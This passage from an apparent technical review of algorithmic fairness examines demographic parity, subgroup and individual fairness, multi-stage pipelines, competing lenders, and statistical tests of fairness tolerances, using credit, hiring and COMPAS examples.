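When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity made the bank lend so much to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on their average score as profit maximisation. When a default cost the bank ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously, and neither criterion lowered the group's average score.

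The result for demographic parity depends on the assumed penalty. If a default lowered the borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, and the bank could lend to many more people before doing any harm. The model also stops after one round and leaves out what borrowers do with the money. A refused applicant may lose a home or a business without any change in credit score. The simulation shows that closing a gap in acceptance rates can hurt the people it is meant to help, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

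Liu and colleagues also find that fairness criteria are more likely to help when a bank underestimates how reliably the protected group repays loans. Such a bank lends the group too little, so pushing it to lend more corrects some of the error, and it can increase lending further before it does harm. An auditor would therefore want to know whether the bank's estimates are accurate for each group before deciding how small the tolerance should be.

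### When the criterion does not match what people want

A tolerance can also hurt the protected group if it limits a statistic that has little to do with what people want from the decision. The bank's false positive rates are 0.19 in the protected group and 0.08 in the standard group. To bring this gap within 0.05 without changing how it treats the standard group, the bank would have to refuse 39 of the 130 future defaulters it now accepts in the protected group. If a default costs the borrower $5,000, these refusals would save the group $195,000.

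In other cases, people may prefer a loan they will default on to no loan. This was true in the mortgage case once savings were counted consistently, because defaulting left a borrower 60,000 better off than being refused. At 60,000 each, the 39 refusals would cost the protected group more than two million. The false positive rate changes by the same amount in both cases, so it cannot show whether the smaller tolerance helped.

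People in the same group can also value a loan differently, depending on whether they can borrow elsewhere. Suppose a retrained classifier accepts 50 more people in the protected group who have other offers and would gain only $500 each from this loan. It also refuses 20 people in that group whom it used to accept, who have no other lender and would each have gained $10,000. The protected group's acceptance rate rises from 37% to 40%, which closes the gap with the standard group, but the protected group's members are $175,000 worse off in total.

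### Can a constrained policy still be Pareto optimal?

Whether a policy with a fairness constraint is Pareto dominated depends on whose interests count and how much each outcome is worth to them, so these examples don't show that every such policy is dominated. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) studies policies that trade off profit against social welfare. According to the paper, fairness-constrained policies with a separate cutoff for each group, and their softer, epsilon-fair versions, are special cases of this trade-off.

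Suppose a regulator pays a lender for each acceptance in the protected group and charges it for each acceptance in the standard group. With suitable amounts, a profit-maximising lender will choose the same cutoffs as it would under a tolerance on acceptance rates. The tolerance therefore implies a set of welfare weights under which the lender's policy is the best available.

Those weights may be hard to defend, because they treat an acceptance in the standard group as a harm in itself. The policy is optimal only for someone who wants to hold that group back. If we think a loan to someone in the group is good, or even neutral, the case is the same as that of the lender that accepts 56% of both groups and could accept 60% of the standard group without making anybody worse off.

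The weights are easier to justify when the number of acceptances is fixed. A university with 1,000 places to fill can admit more people from one group only by admitting fewer from the other, so it can favour the protected group without treating anyone's admission as a harm. Hu and Chen prove that for any set of decisions, there are welfare weights under which a planner with a fixed number of acceptances would make those decisions. The Pareto objection is thus much stronger against a tolerance for lenders, who can make fewer loans, than against one for a university that fills all its places.

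### Is equality worth having if it helps nobody?

Some people would reject the objection even for lenders. Strict egalitarians believe that equality is good in itself, so they consider 45% for both groups better in at least one respect than 60% and 50%. Few philosophers think that only equality matters. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and could agree that the equal policy is worse overall. Critics deny that it is better in any respect, because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

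Another reply is that unequal treatment wrongs people even if equal treatment would bring them no material gain. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), men challenged a rule that gave certain Social Security benefits to wives and widows but not to husbands and widowers. As Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the case, the injury was the stigma of discriminatory treatment, not the lost money, so denying the benefits to women could remedy it. If being treated as an equal is part of a person's welfare, a measure of welfare that counts only acceptances leaves out something important, and a policy that seems Pareto dominated by that measure may not be.

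But levelling down can also express contempt, even when everyone loses the same thing. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), although the city had plainly preferred having no pools to sharing them. By contrast, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. The halt was meant to be temporary, and gay and lesbian residents saw it as support.

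Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage or pressures an institution to change. They give the example of American colleges that spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Most colleges couldn't afford to raise women's funding to the same level, so some of the money has to come from men's sports. But Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers who level down a classifier rarely offer any such justification.

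The argument from equal standing is also weaker for many classifiers than for swimming pools. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first improve its detection rate for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. They could then close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients. No Black patient would be treated better, and few patients of either group would know about the change, so it is hard to see how it would show anyone more respect.

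### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", which requires every group's rate to reach a minimum, so a developer gains nothing by lowering the higher rate. On the Adult data, they raised the rate of favourable decisions for women to match the rate for men, without changing any decisions about men. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. They also tried a lower minimum, which gave women the same rate as ordinary parity did but left men's rate unchanged, and this reduced accuracy less than ordinary parity did. Both results come from the data used to train the models, so they may not hold for new people.

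A minimum acceptance rate prevents levelling down but not excessive lending. In the credit-score example, a minimum of 80% would still lower the protected group's average score by 3 points, while a minimum of 40% would raise it by 12, the largest gain that lending can produce in that example. A medical screening system can similarly reach any minimum detection rate by flagging more healthy people, some of whom will then have treatment they don't need.

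## What a single comparison of two groups leaves out

A minimum rate, like a tolerance, applies only to the groups an auditor compares. People also belong to narrower groups, such as Black women or men over 60. A classifier can treat some of these narrower groups far worse than others even when all the groups the auditor compares have equal rates.

### Equal by sex and equal by race

Kearns and colleagues imagine a population in which sex and race are unrelated and the four combinations in the table are equally common. The classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

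| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women have the same acceptance rate, and so do Black and white people, yet the classifier rejects every Black woman. Equalized odds doesn't reveal the problem either. If half the people in each combination of race and sex would repay a loan, the true and false positive rates are 50% for men, women, Black people and white people.

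An auditor could compare the four combinations directly, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and more than 59,000 subgroups if a subgroup can leave some attributes unspecified. The auditor also can't demand equality for every possible set of people because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier could then be called unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes.

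### Weighting a gap by the size of the subgroup

For each of these subgroups, their criterion requires that

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

Black men in the example make up a quarter of the population, and their acceptance rate is 0.50 above the overall rate, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. A version for false positive rates instead weights the gap by the share of the population that is in the subgroup and has a bad true outcome.

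When a subgroup's acceptance rate is below the overall rate, the weighted gap measures how many acceptances it is missing as a share of the whole population. Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of a population of 100,000 and its acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate. Its 2,000 members receive 1,000 fewer acceptances than they would at the overall rate, which is 1% of the population, so the weighted gap is 0.01. A subgroup that makes up half the population has the same weighted gap if its rate is two points below the overall rate. With a γ of 0.01, a lender could refuse every member of any subgroup that makes up less than 1% of the population and still stay within the limit.

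Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. But their single limit also allows large gaps in subgroups that are big enough to measure. An auditor with plenty of data could instead set a minimum subgroup size and an unweighted limit on the gap in each subgroup that meets it.

A value of γ is also easy to mistake for an ordinary epsilon. If two halves of a population have acceptance rates of 0.60 and 0.40, each rate is 0.10 from the overall rate, and the weighted gap is 0.05. A γ of 0.05 therefore permits a difference of 0.20 between the two halves' rates.

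### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

With thousands of subgroups, it is hard to find the one with the largest weighted gap. Kearns and colleagues show that this is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. The classifier in the table accepts half of all people, so guessing the same decision for everybody would be right 50% of the time. Guessing that it accepts Black men and refuses everybody else is right 75% of the time. For any classifier that accepts half the population, a subgroup with a weighted gap of c allows guesses that are right with probability 1/2 + 2c, and guesses with that accuracy identify a subgroup with a weighted gap of c.

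Computer scientists have long known that this kind of prediction is intractable in the worst case, even with very simple rules. The equivalence therefore implies that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can audit every population for subgroups defined by combinations of attributes, or by whether a weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cutoff. But ordinary learning software often predicts well in practice, so an auditor can use it to look for subgroups. The auditor can directly check any large gap the software finds, but a badly treated subgroup may still exist if it finds none.

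Kearns and colleagues built this search into training. Each round, one program trains a classifier that balances accuracy against penalties for the subgroups found so far, and another looks for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap in false positive rates. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

In a test of the method, classifiers predicted which of 1,994 American communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. Subgroups were sets of communities defined by weighted sums of 18 characteristics, most of them racial. Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The trained classifiers ranged from an error rate of about 21% with no detectable unfairness to about 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025. If the low-crime communities in the worst-treated subgroup made up 5% of all communities, even that small weighted gap would mean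 their false positive rate differed from the overall rate by 50 percentage points.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) examined whether such gaps arise unintentionally, using the crime data and three other data sets, on bar exam results, students' grades and income. When they trained classifiers to equalise false positive rates only across groups defined by one attribute at a time, they often found substantial subgroup gaps. Training classifiers directly to reduce these gaps shrank them a good deal, with a mild loss of accuracy. However, the data sets had only 396 to 2,053 records, and the researchers measured everything on the training data, so both the gaps and the accuracy could differ for new people.

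### Which members of a group the classifier accepts

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a lender can accept the required share of each group but choose the wrong applicants. Comparing more subgroups does not answer this objection. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will justify rejecting the group later. They report that a variant apparently happens in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether the firms invite the best ones.

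It can also happen through ignorance. In another of their examples, the most talented people in a minority culture go into engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the reverse is true in the majority culture. An employer that doesn't know this and looks for talent among economics graduates will find the strongest people in the majority and the weaker ones in the minority, even if it hires from both groups at the same rate.

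Equal opportunity would expose a lender that accepted only future defaulters from one group, because its true positive rate for that group would be zero. But a true positive rate of 0.72 doesn't identify the 28% of good applicants who were rejected. They could be borderline cases, or people with excellent records rejected because their surnames come late in the alphabet.

The rule that Dwork and colleagues prefer, similar treatment for similar people, needs a measure of distance, d(x, y), between any two people x and y for the task at hand, with 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way. The classifier gives each person a probability of acceptance, and for every pair,

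|probability for x − probability for y| ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 65% and 75%. An ordinary cutoff breaks this rule because an applicant just above it is certain to get the loan, while a nearly identical applicant just below it is certain to be refused. To satisfy the rule, the classifier's decisions near the cutoff must be partly random, with the chance of approval changing gradually. Two identical applicants may then get different decisions, even though they had the same chance of approval.

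The main difficulty is who decides how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They mention credit scores as a measure that lenders already use. But if a score understates how reliable one group is, a lender can follow the rule perfectly and still repeat the error in its decisions. They write that software can help to build a measure within one group, but that comparing people from different groups may take human judgement. Disputes about discrimination are likely to be about those comparisons, so adopting the rule leaves people to settle them when they choose the measure.

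### When similar treatment and equal rates conflict

The rule limits the gap in acceptance rates if the groups are similar. Suppose we pair each member of one group with a member of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average is the earthmover distance between the groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that this distance equals the largest acceptance gap the rule allows, as long as no two people are more than 1 apart. If the earthmover distance is 0.03, any classifier that follows the rule also satisfies demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.03.

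When two groups differ widely, the same rule can accept them at very different rates. In an example adapted from theirs, 90% of the protected group and 10% of everyone else have low credit scores, and the distance between a low and a high score is 1. A lender that accepts all the high scorers and none of the low scorers treats similar people identically, but it accepts 10% of the protected group and 90% of everyone else. To equalise the rates, it must either treat people with the same score differently or ignore the scores.

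When society wants equal acceptance rates across groups anyway, Dwork and colleagues keep the rule that similar people be treated similarly within each group, but relax it between groups. The strongest applicants in the protected group are then treated like the strongest applicants elsewhere, even if their scores are lower. This prevents a lender from meeting its target by approving weaker members of the group over stronger ones. It also fits one argument for affirmative action, that scores don't reflect potential people lacked the resources to develop.

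### Measuring inequality between individuals

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, object that the similarity rule gives only a yes or a no, and that some absurd classifiers satisfy it. A classifier that releases every defendant before trial satisfies the rule, and so does one that reverses every decision of a classifier that already satisfies it. They prefer a number that can rank unfair classifiers, and they take one from the economics of income inequality.

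Each person receives a benefit b = Ŷ − Y + 1. This is 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an acceptance the person did not deserve and 0 for a refusal the person did not deserve. With n people and an average benefit of μ, the overall unfairness is

I = (1 ÷ 2n) × Σ [(bᵢ ÷ μ)² − 1],

which is zero when everyone has the same benefit. The index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is what remains if we give everybody their group's average benefit, and the within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

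In one of their examples, ten people are divided into three groups and a classifier accepts exactly half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it refuses two of the five people who deserve acceptance and accepts two of the five who don't. The index is 0.2, and only 0.025 of that is the between-group part. For the bank in the first section, with equal numbers in each group, the index is 0.095 and the between-group part is 0.004, or about 4% of the total.

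Speicher and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. As they varied the cutoff for a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, overall unfairness peaked near 0.6, while the between-group part never exceeded 0.01. The between-group share grew when they combined sex, race and age into finer groups, and it must reach 100% when every person is a separate group. Three types of classifier with similar accuracy and overall unfairness had quite different between-group shares, so an auditor who looked only at groups would judge some fairer than others.

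Tightening a constraint on the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants reduced the between-group part of the unfairness index, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and over part of the range the overall index rose too. A general version of this result has also been proved. If the classifier with the lowest overall unfairness at a required level of accuracy does not also have the smallest between-group part, a developer who minimises only the between-group part will end up with more overall unfairness than necessary.

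These results don't show that group gaps are minor, because the index squares differences, which shrinks gaps between averages. The bank's groups differ by 0.17 in average benefit, whereas a wrongly refused applicant and a wrongly accepted one differ by 2. The peak of 0.6 also has little to do with realistic decisions. Because about 55% of the defendants did not reoffend, a classifier that labelled all defendants high-risk would score 0.61. At the cutoffs Speicher and colleagues used to compare the three classifiers, the index was between 0.13 and 0.15.

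Labelling every defendant low-risk would score only 0.06. The index therefore rates releasing everybody as fairer than any of the three trained classifiers, although Speicher and colleagues used this same case as an objection to the similarity rule. This happens because the index treats an undeserved acceptance as the best result, with a benefit of 2. That value may suit a defendant who goes free, but an undeserved loan is the worst result for a borrower who defaults and loses $5,000. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the values should depend on the context. But the index can't take negative benefits, and adding a constant to avoid them changes the result, as it does for ratios of expected utility. Adding 1 to every benefit in the ten-person example cuts the index from 0.2 to 0.05.

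### Small gaps at several stages

Many decisions have several steps. An employer may screen CVs, set a test, hold two interviews and check references, and an auditor may examine each step separately. Suppose 80% of the standard group and 76% of the protected group pass each step. The gap at each step is 0.04, which is within a tolerance of 0.05.

| Steps | Standard group passing all | Protected group passing all | Difference | Ratio |
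|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.040 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.439 | 0.073 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.254 | 0.074 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.60 |

After five steps, the process fails both the tolerance of 0.05 and the four-fifths rule. After ten, the difference in success rates is back within the tolerance because so few people are left in either group, although a member of the protected group is only 60% as likely to succeed as a member of the other group. The ratio of success rates is more informative here because the final ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. To keep the final ratio at 0.8 or more after five steps, each step needs a ratio of about 0.956.

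Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017) prove a version of this for equal opportunity in *Fair Pipelines*. A qualified applicant's chance of being hired is the chance of an interview multiplied by the chance of a job offer after the interview. The ratio between the two groups' chances of being hired is therefore the product of the ratios at each stage, so a preference at one stage can cancel a disadvantage at the other. In their example, an employer has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, all equally likely to be qualified, and hires two people. With no preference, it hires 0.2 minority applicants on average. If it makes qualified minority applicants three times as likely as qualified majority applicants to pass either one of the stages, the average rises to 0.5.

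The proof assumes that the interview stage gives equal chances to people qualified for the job. An employer who screens CVs may instead give equal chances to people with good CVs. Suppose that 90 of every 100 qualified people in the standard group have good CVs, compared with 60 of every 100 in the protected group, perhaps because fewer people in the protected group had anyone to advise them. In both groups, the employer interviews 80% of those with good CVs and hires half of the qualified people it interviews. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own standard, but the employer hires 36 of every 100 qualified people in the standard group and 24 of every 100 in the protected group.

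A later stage can't always make up for an earlier one. Bower and colleagues note that if the employer interviews only one or two minority applicants, it can hire at most one or two.

The rule that similar people should receive similar treatment has the same weakness. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and have chances of 0.80 and 0.75 of passing each of five steps, their chances of passing all five are 0.33 and 0.24, a gap of 0.09. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) studies this problem, and *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) covers combinations of classifiers more broadly. *From Models to Systems* (2024) extends this work to recommender systems and summarises the research on group and individual fairness as finding that fair components may not produce a fair final outcome.

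### Two fair lenders and one unfair market

People can also face several classifiers at once. Suppose two lenders each accept 80% of the good borrowers in both groups, so each satisfies equal opportunity exactly. Each lender trained its own model for the standard group, and the two models' mistakes are independent. Neither lender has much data on the protected group, so both buy the same model for it from an outside company.

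A good borrower in the standard group goes without an offer only if both lenders wrongly refuse, which happens 4% of the time, so 96% get at least one offer. In the protected group, the second lender also refuses everyone the first refuses, so only 80% of good borrowers get an offer. A regulator who audits the lenders separately will miss this gap of 16 percentage points, because neither lender's records show whom the other turned away.

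The example comes from Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*. They prove that when two lenders each satisfy equal opportunity, the gap in the share of good borrowers with at least one offer is

√(β₁(1 − β₁)) × √(β₂(1 − β₂)) × |ρ₀ − ρ₁|,

where β₁ and β₂ are the lenders' false negative rates. For each group, ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about good borrowers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. With both false negative rates at 0.20, the first two factors multiply to 0.16. The worst possible gap is 0.20, which occurs if the lenders never refuse the same good borrower in one group and always do in the other. More accurate lenders have a lower worst case.

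A gap can also arise when the lenders' mistakes are independent in both groups but some people can apply to only one lender. If everyone in the standard group can apply to both lenders but only half the protected group can, 96% of the standard group and 88% of the protected group get at least one offer.

These figures assume that a second offer is worth nothing to someone who already has one. The average good borrower gets 1.6 offers in either group, so if the second offer were worth as much as the first, there would be no gap in welfare. Gradwohl and colleagues show that the gap shrinks steadily as the value of the second offer rises from nothing to that of the first, then reverses if two offers are worth more than twice as much as one. A second loan offer mainly helps a borrower get better terms, so most of the gap would probably remain for loans.

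### Can making each lender fairer make the market less fair?

Gradwohl and colleagues also give examples in which the market is fair until the lenders adjust their classifiers to satisfy equal opportunity. In one, two lenders use the same model for group A and refuse the same 10% of its good borrowers. Each refuses 20% of the good borrowers in group B, but only 10% are refused by both, so 90% of good borrowers in each group get at least one offer. Each lender then reverses half its refusals of good borrowers in group B, so that it refuses 10% in both groups. If the lenders choose which refusals to reverse independently and at random, 97.5% of good borrowers in group B now get an offer, compared with 90% in group A. The market gap has grown from zero to 7.5 percentage points, but no good borrower is worse off.

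In their other example, one lender serves both groups, accepting every good borrower in group A but only some of those in group B. Another lender serves only group B and never makes a mistake, so every good borrower in either group can get a loan. If the first lender satisfies equal opportunity by refusing 20% of good borrowers in group A as well, those people cannot get a loan elsewhere, and group B gains nothing. The regulator would record this levelling down as an improvement.

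To see how often adjustments widen the market gap, researchers trained pairs of classifiers on samples from about 890,000 Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2015. The public data don't include race or sex, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. They made the adjustments with Fairlearn and ran each experiment 500 times at each of six training sizes. When both lenders served everyone and each trained on 300 loans, the market gap grew in roughly three-quarters or more of the runs. With 100,000 loans, it grew in between 16% and 30%. When one lender served only people with mortgages, the share of runs in which the gap grew fell from more than half with 300 loans to zero with 100,000.

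The frequencies don't show how much the gap grew. In a run that Gradwohl and colleagues single out, it rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, so a regulator with a tolerance of 5 percentage points would have passed the market both times. With the largest training sets, the adjustments usually did not widen the gap. The experiments show that adjusting each lender separately can make the market less fair, but the theoretical example of the shared model is more concerning. Its 16-point gap does not depend on small samples and remains however carefully a regulator checks each lender.

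## Testing a tolerance on limited data

Even with one classifier and two groups, an auditor usually has records of only some decisions. The gap in those records can be within the tolerance when the true gap, among everyone who might apply, exceeds it, or vice versa.

### The measured gap and the true gap

Suppose an auditor checks 200 decisions from each group, and both acceptance rates are near 50%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is

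√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.05.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the typical error is as large as the tolerance. A classifier with no true gap fails about 30% of the time, and one with a true gap of 0.10, twice the tolerance, passes about one time in six. Because the usual definition takes the absolute value of the gap, chance differences in either direction count against the classifier, and the measured gap averages 0.04 even when the true gap is zero.

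Collecting more data reduces the standard error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many people. To get it down to 0.005, the auditor would need 20,000 decisions from each group. The agencies behind the four-fifths rule allowed for small samples case by case. With a statistical test, the auditor instead sets in advance how often the verdict will be wrong.

### Presuming that the classifier complies

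A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the auditor keeps unless the data fit it poorly. Many fairness tests use exact equality as the null, so with enough data they reject almost any classifier. With 200,000 people in each group, a true gap of 0.01 is more than six standard errors from zero.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that the gap lies between zero and the tolerance. The auditor must decide beforehand which direction of the gap counts as adverse. The paper offers one test for certifying a violation, when a false accusation would do serious harm, and two for early warning, when missing a violation would be worse.

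The certification test gives a score of zero if the measured gap is within the tolerance. If it is larger, the test reweights the people in the sample until their gap equals the tolerance, and the score measures how uneven the weights have to be. This technique, called empirical likelihood, doesn't assume that the data follow any particular distribution. In large samples, the score is close to

((measured gap − ε) ÷ standard error)².

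Tang and colleagues choose the cutoff for the hardest case, where the true gap exactly equals the tolerance. The score is then zero about half the time, and a test with a cutoff of 2.71 wrongly indicates a violation 5% of the time. If the true gap is smaller than the tolerance, the chance of this error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

With 200 people per group, the auditor's test finds a violation only if the measured gap exceeds about 0.13. If the true gap is 0.10, the test detects the violation 26% of the time. The auditor would need about 1,240 people per group to raise that to 80%.

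### Early warnings

The two early-warning tests, SEL and ASEL, split a group's data in half and pair each person in one half with someone in the other. They always count evidence from the differences within pairs, and they add evidence from the pairs' sums if those sums suggest a gap well above the tolerance. With the settings used in the simulations, both tests flag about 5% of groups that are safely within the tolerance. When the true gap equals the tolerance, SEL flags about 9% and ASEL 12.6%.

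The paired differences in this design carry no information about the gap, because both members of a pair come from the same group and the difference between them averages zero however badly the classifier treats that group. Any flags these differences produce are therefore random. In large samples, ASEL amounts to an ordinary test with a false-alarm rate of 8% at the tolerance, plus a random flag for 5% of the groups that this test clears.

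An auditor who wants more warnings would do better to loosen the certification test's cutoff. If the test flagged 12.6% of groups exactly at the tolerance, as ASEL does, it would detect a violation two standard errors beyond the tolerance 80% of the time, compared with 74% for ASEL. It would also flag almost no groups well within the tolerance.

### A certified violation in the COMPAS data

Tang and colleagues applied their tests to COMPAS defendants with a risk score of 5 or more out of 10, which they treated as a high-risk label. They compared the shares of Black and white defendants with this label who went on to reoffend. The share was higher among Black defendants, and using the certification test, they found with 90% confidence that the true gap was at least 2.51 percentage points. This is enough to show a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three.

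A gap in this direction means that the label was right more often for Black defendants, so it isn't clear that the gap harmed them. The lower limit is also too high. The theory behind it requires the white defendants' rate to be known almost exactly, but Tang and colleagues estimated that rate from the same data. In ProPublica's counts, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants with the label reoffended, as did 505 of 854 white defendants. Uncertainty in the Black defendants' rate alone gives a standard error of 0.010, which reproduces the published limit. Including uncertainty in the white defendants' rate raises the standard error to 0.020 and lowers the limit to about 1.3 points. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.6 points, so the test no longer certifies a violation of the one-point tolerance, although Tang and colleagues report that it does.

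### Why "not flagged" does not mean fair

If a test presumes compliance, the auditor has to prove a violation, and a small sample rarely contains enough evidence. The test found no violation 74% of the time for the classifier with a true gap of 0.10, so passing it is weak evidence that a classifier is fair.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever a test fails to reject exact equality. A classifier with a true gap of 0.10 would get the certificate about half the time with 200 people per group, and 83% of the time with 50 per group. A developer could therefore improve its chances by supplying less data.

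New York City's Local Law 144 may create the same incentive. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit, and the city's rules call for enough past data to make the audit "statistically significant". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law doesn't specify a null hypothesis. If auditors presume compliance, employers have a reason to release as little data as possible. A fair employer may also be unable to meet the requirement, because a test can give significant evidence only against its null hypothesis. The rules also bar auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so the analysis excludes applicants who don't report these, which shrinks the sample further.

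The tester's starting presumption matters most when a group is small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an "optimist", who presumes that a model is fair, with a "pessimist", who presumes that it isn't. Suppose a model must be right for at least 70% of each group. In a group of 1,000, the optimist finds a violation if the measured accuracy is below about 67%. By the same formula, in a group of 20, the optimist would find no violation even if the model was right for only 11 people. The pessimist would clear the model for that group only if it was right for at least 17.

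### Making the developer prove compliance

The reverse test's null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. Drug regulators have long used this approach, called equivalence testing, to check that two medicines have nearly the same effect. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) adapts it to fairness audits.

The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the sampling were repeated many times, 90% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. The classifier passes if the whole interval lies between −ε and +ε, and fails if the whole interval lies outside those limits. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. Anterior, which makes software for deciding whether a health insurer will approve a treatment in advance, evaluates its own system similarly. *Anterior's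 Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) uses an ordinary significance test only for initial screening, and bases the main assessment on whether confidence intervals stay within a preset tolerance.

The table compares three rules at a tolerance of 0.05, again with acceptance rates near 50%.

| True gap | People per group | Passes if the auditor just compares the measured gap with 0.05 | Escapes a finding if the auditor presumes compliance | Passes if the auditor presumes a violation |
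|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 71% | over 99% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 200 | 17% | 74% | 0% |
| 0 | 2,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 87% |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |

With 200 people per group, no classifier can pass the reverse test. The confidence interval extends 0.08 on either side of the measured gap, so it can't fit within the tolerance even if the measured gap is zero. A pass becomes possible only at about 540 people per group. A small lender may therefore be unable to prove that it complies, however fair it is. A regulator could let such lenders pool several years of decisions, as long as their rules hadn't changed over those years.

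Huang and Hooker give a formula for the sample size needed, but its result is too small when the true gap is close to zero. For a classifier with no gap, it gives about 1,240 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. The actual chance with that sample size is about 60%, because the formula accounts for the measured gap being too high but not too low. An 80% chance requires about 1,710 people per group. The formula works well for a true gap of 0.02, for which it gives about 3,440 people per group.

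Huang and Hooker tried their method on the premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted for one standard driver in different zip codes. They controlled for average claims costs and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. Premiums were still $34 to $158 a year higher in zip codes where most residents weren't white, and every insurer failed the test. The industry had objected to an earlier analysis of these data because average claims costs are an imperfect measure of each insurer's own risks. Huang and Hooker present their results as an illustration, not as a verdict on any insurer.

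They also found that auditors often calculate the standard error incorrectly. The usual regression formula treats prices as partly random, but a pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same customer, so the uncertainty comes from which customers are in the sample. Correcting the formula changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. Whichever side has the burden of proof, an auditor who uses the wrong formula may pass or fail an insurer by mistake.

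### Testing many subgroups at once

If an auditor tests 20 separate subgroups that are all exactly at the tolerance, and each test has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Both papers by Tang and colleagues handle this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each subgroup, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the true gap equalled the tolerance. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than

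0.05 × (its rank) ÷ (number of subgroups),

and flags that subgroup and all those ranked before it. On average, at most 5% of the flags are then false. The proofs in both papers cover only subgroups that don't overlap. An auditor who tests women, Black people and Black women will count some people more than once, as will anyone who searches the thousands of subgroups that Kearns and colleagues consider.

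Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 subgroups with about 38 people each. They set the tolerance for gaps at 0.25 standard deviations, which is 12.5 percentage points for an acceptance rate near 50%.

| Result | Certification test | SEL | ASEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with a false flag, no true gaps | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| Audits with a false flag, all gaps equal to the tolerance | 5% | 27% | 90% |
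| Violations found, all gaps 0.20 above the tolerance | 12% | 18% | 46% |
| Violations found, all gaps 0.60 above the tolerance | 98% | 96% | 98% |

In the third row, the true gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.225 in acceptance rates, almost twice the tolerance, but the certification test missed 88% of the violations. ASEL found many more, but it also raised a false flag in 90% of audits when every subgroup was exactly at the tolerance, so its flags are useful only as a prompt to collect more data.

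In the COMPAS data, the certification test found a large gap for white women under 25. Among defendants labeled high-risk, these women reoffended at a rate at least 15.4 percentage points below the overall rate, at 90% confidence. The label was wrong unusually often for them, so this gap is easier to see as a harm than the one for Black defendants. But Tang and colleagues calculated confidence limits for each subgroup separately, without adjusting for the number of subgroups they examined, so the most extreme results may partly reflect chance. One of the other subgroups, white women over 45, had only 27 members.

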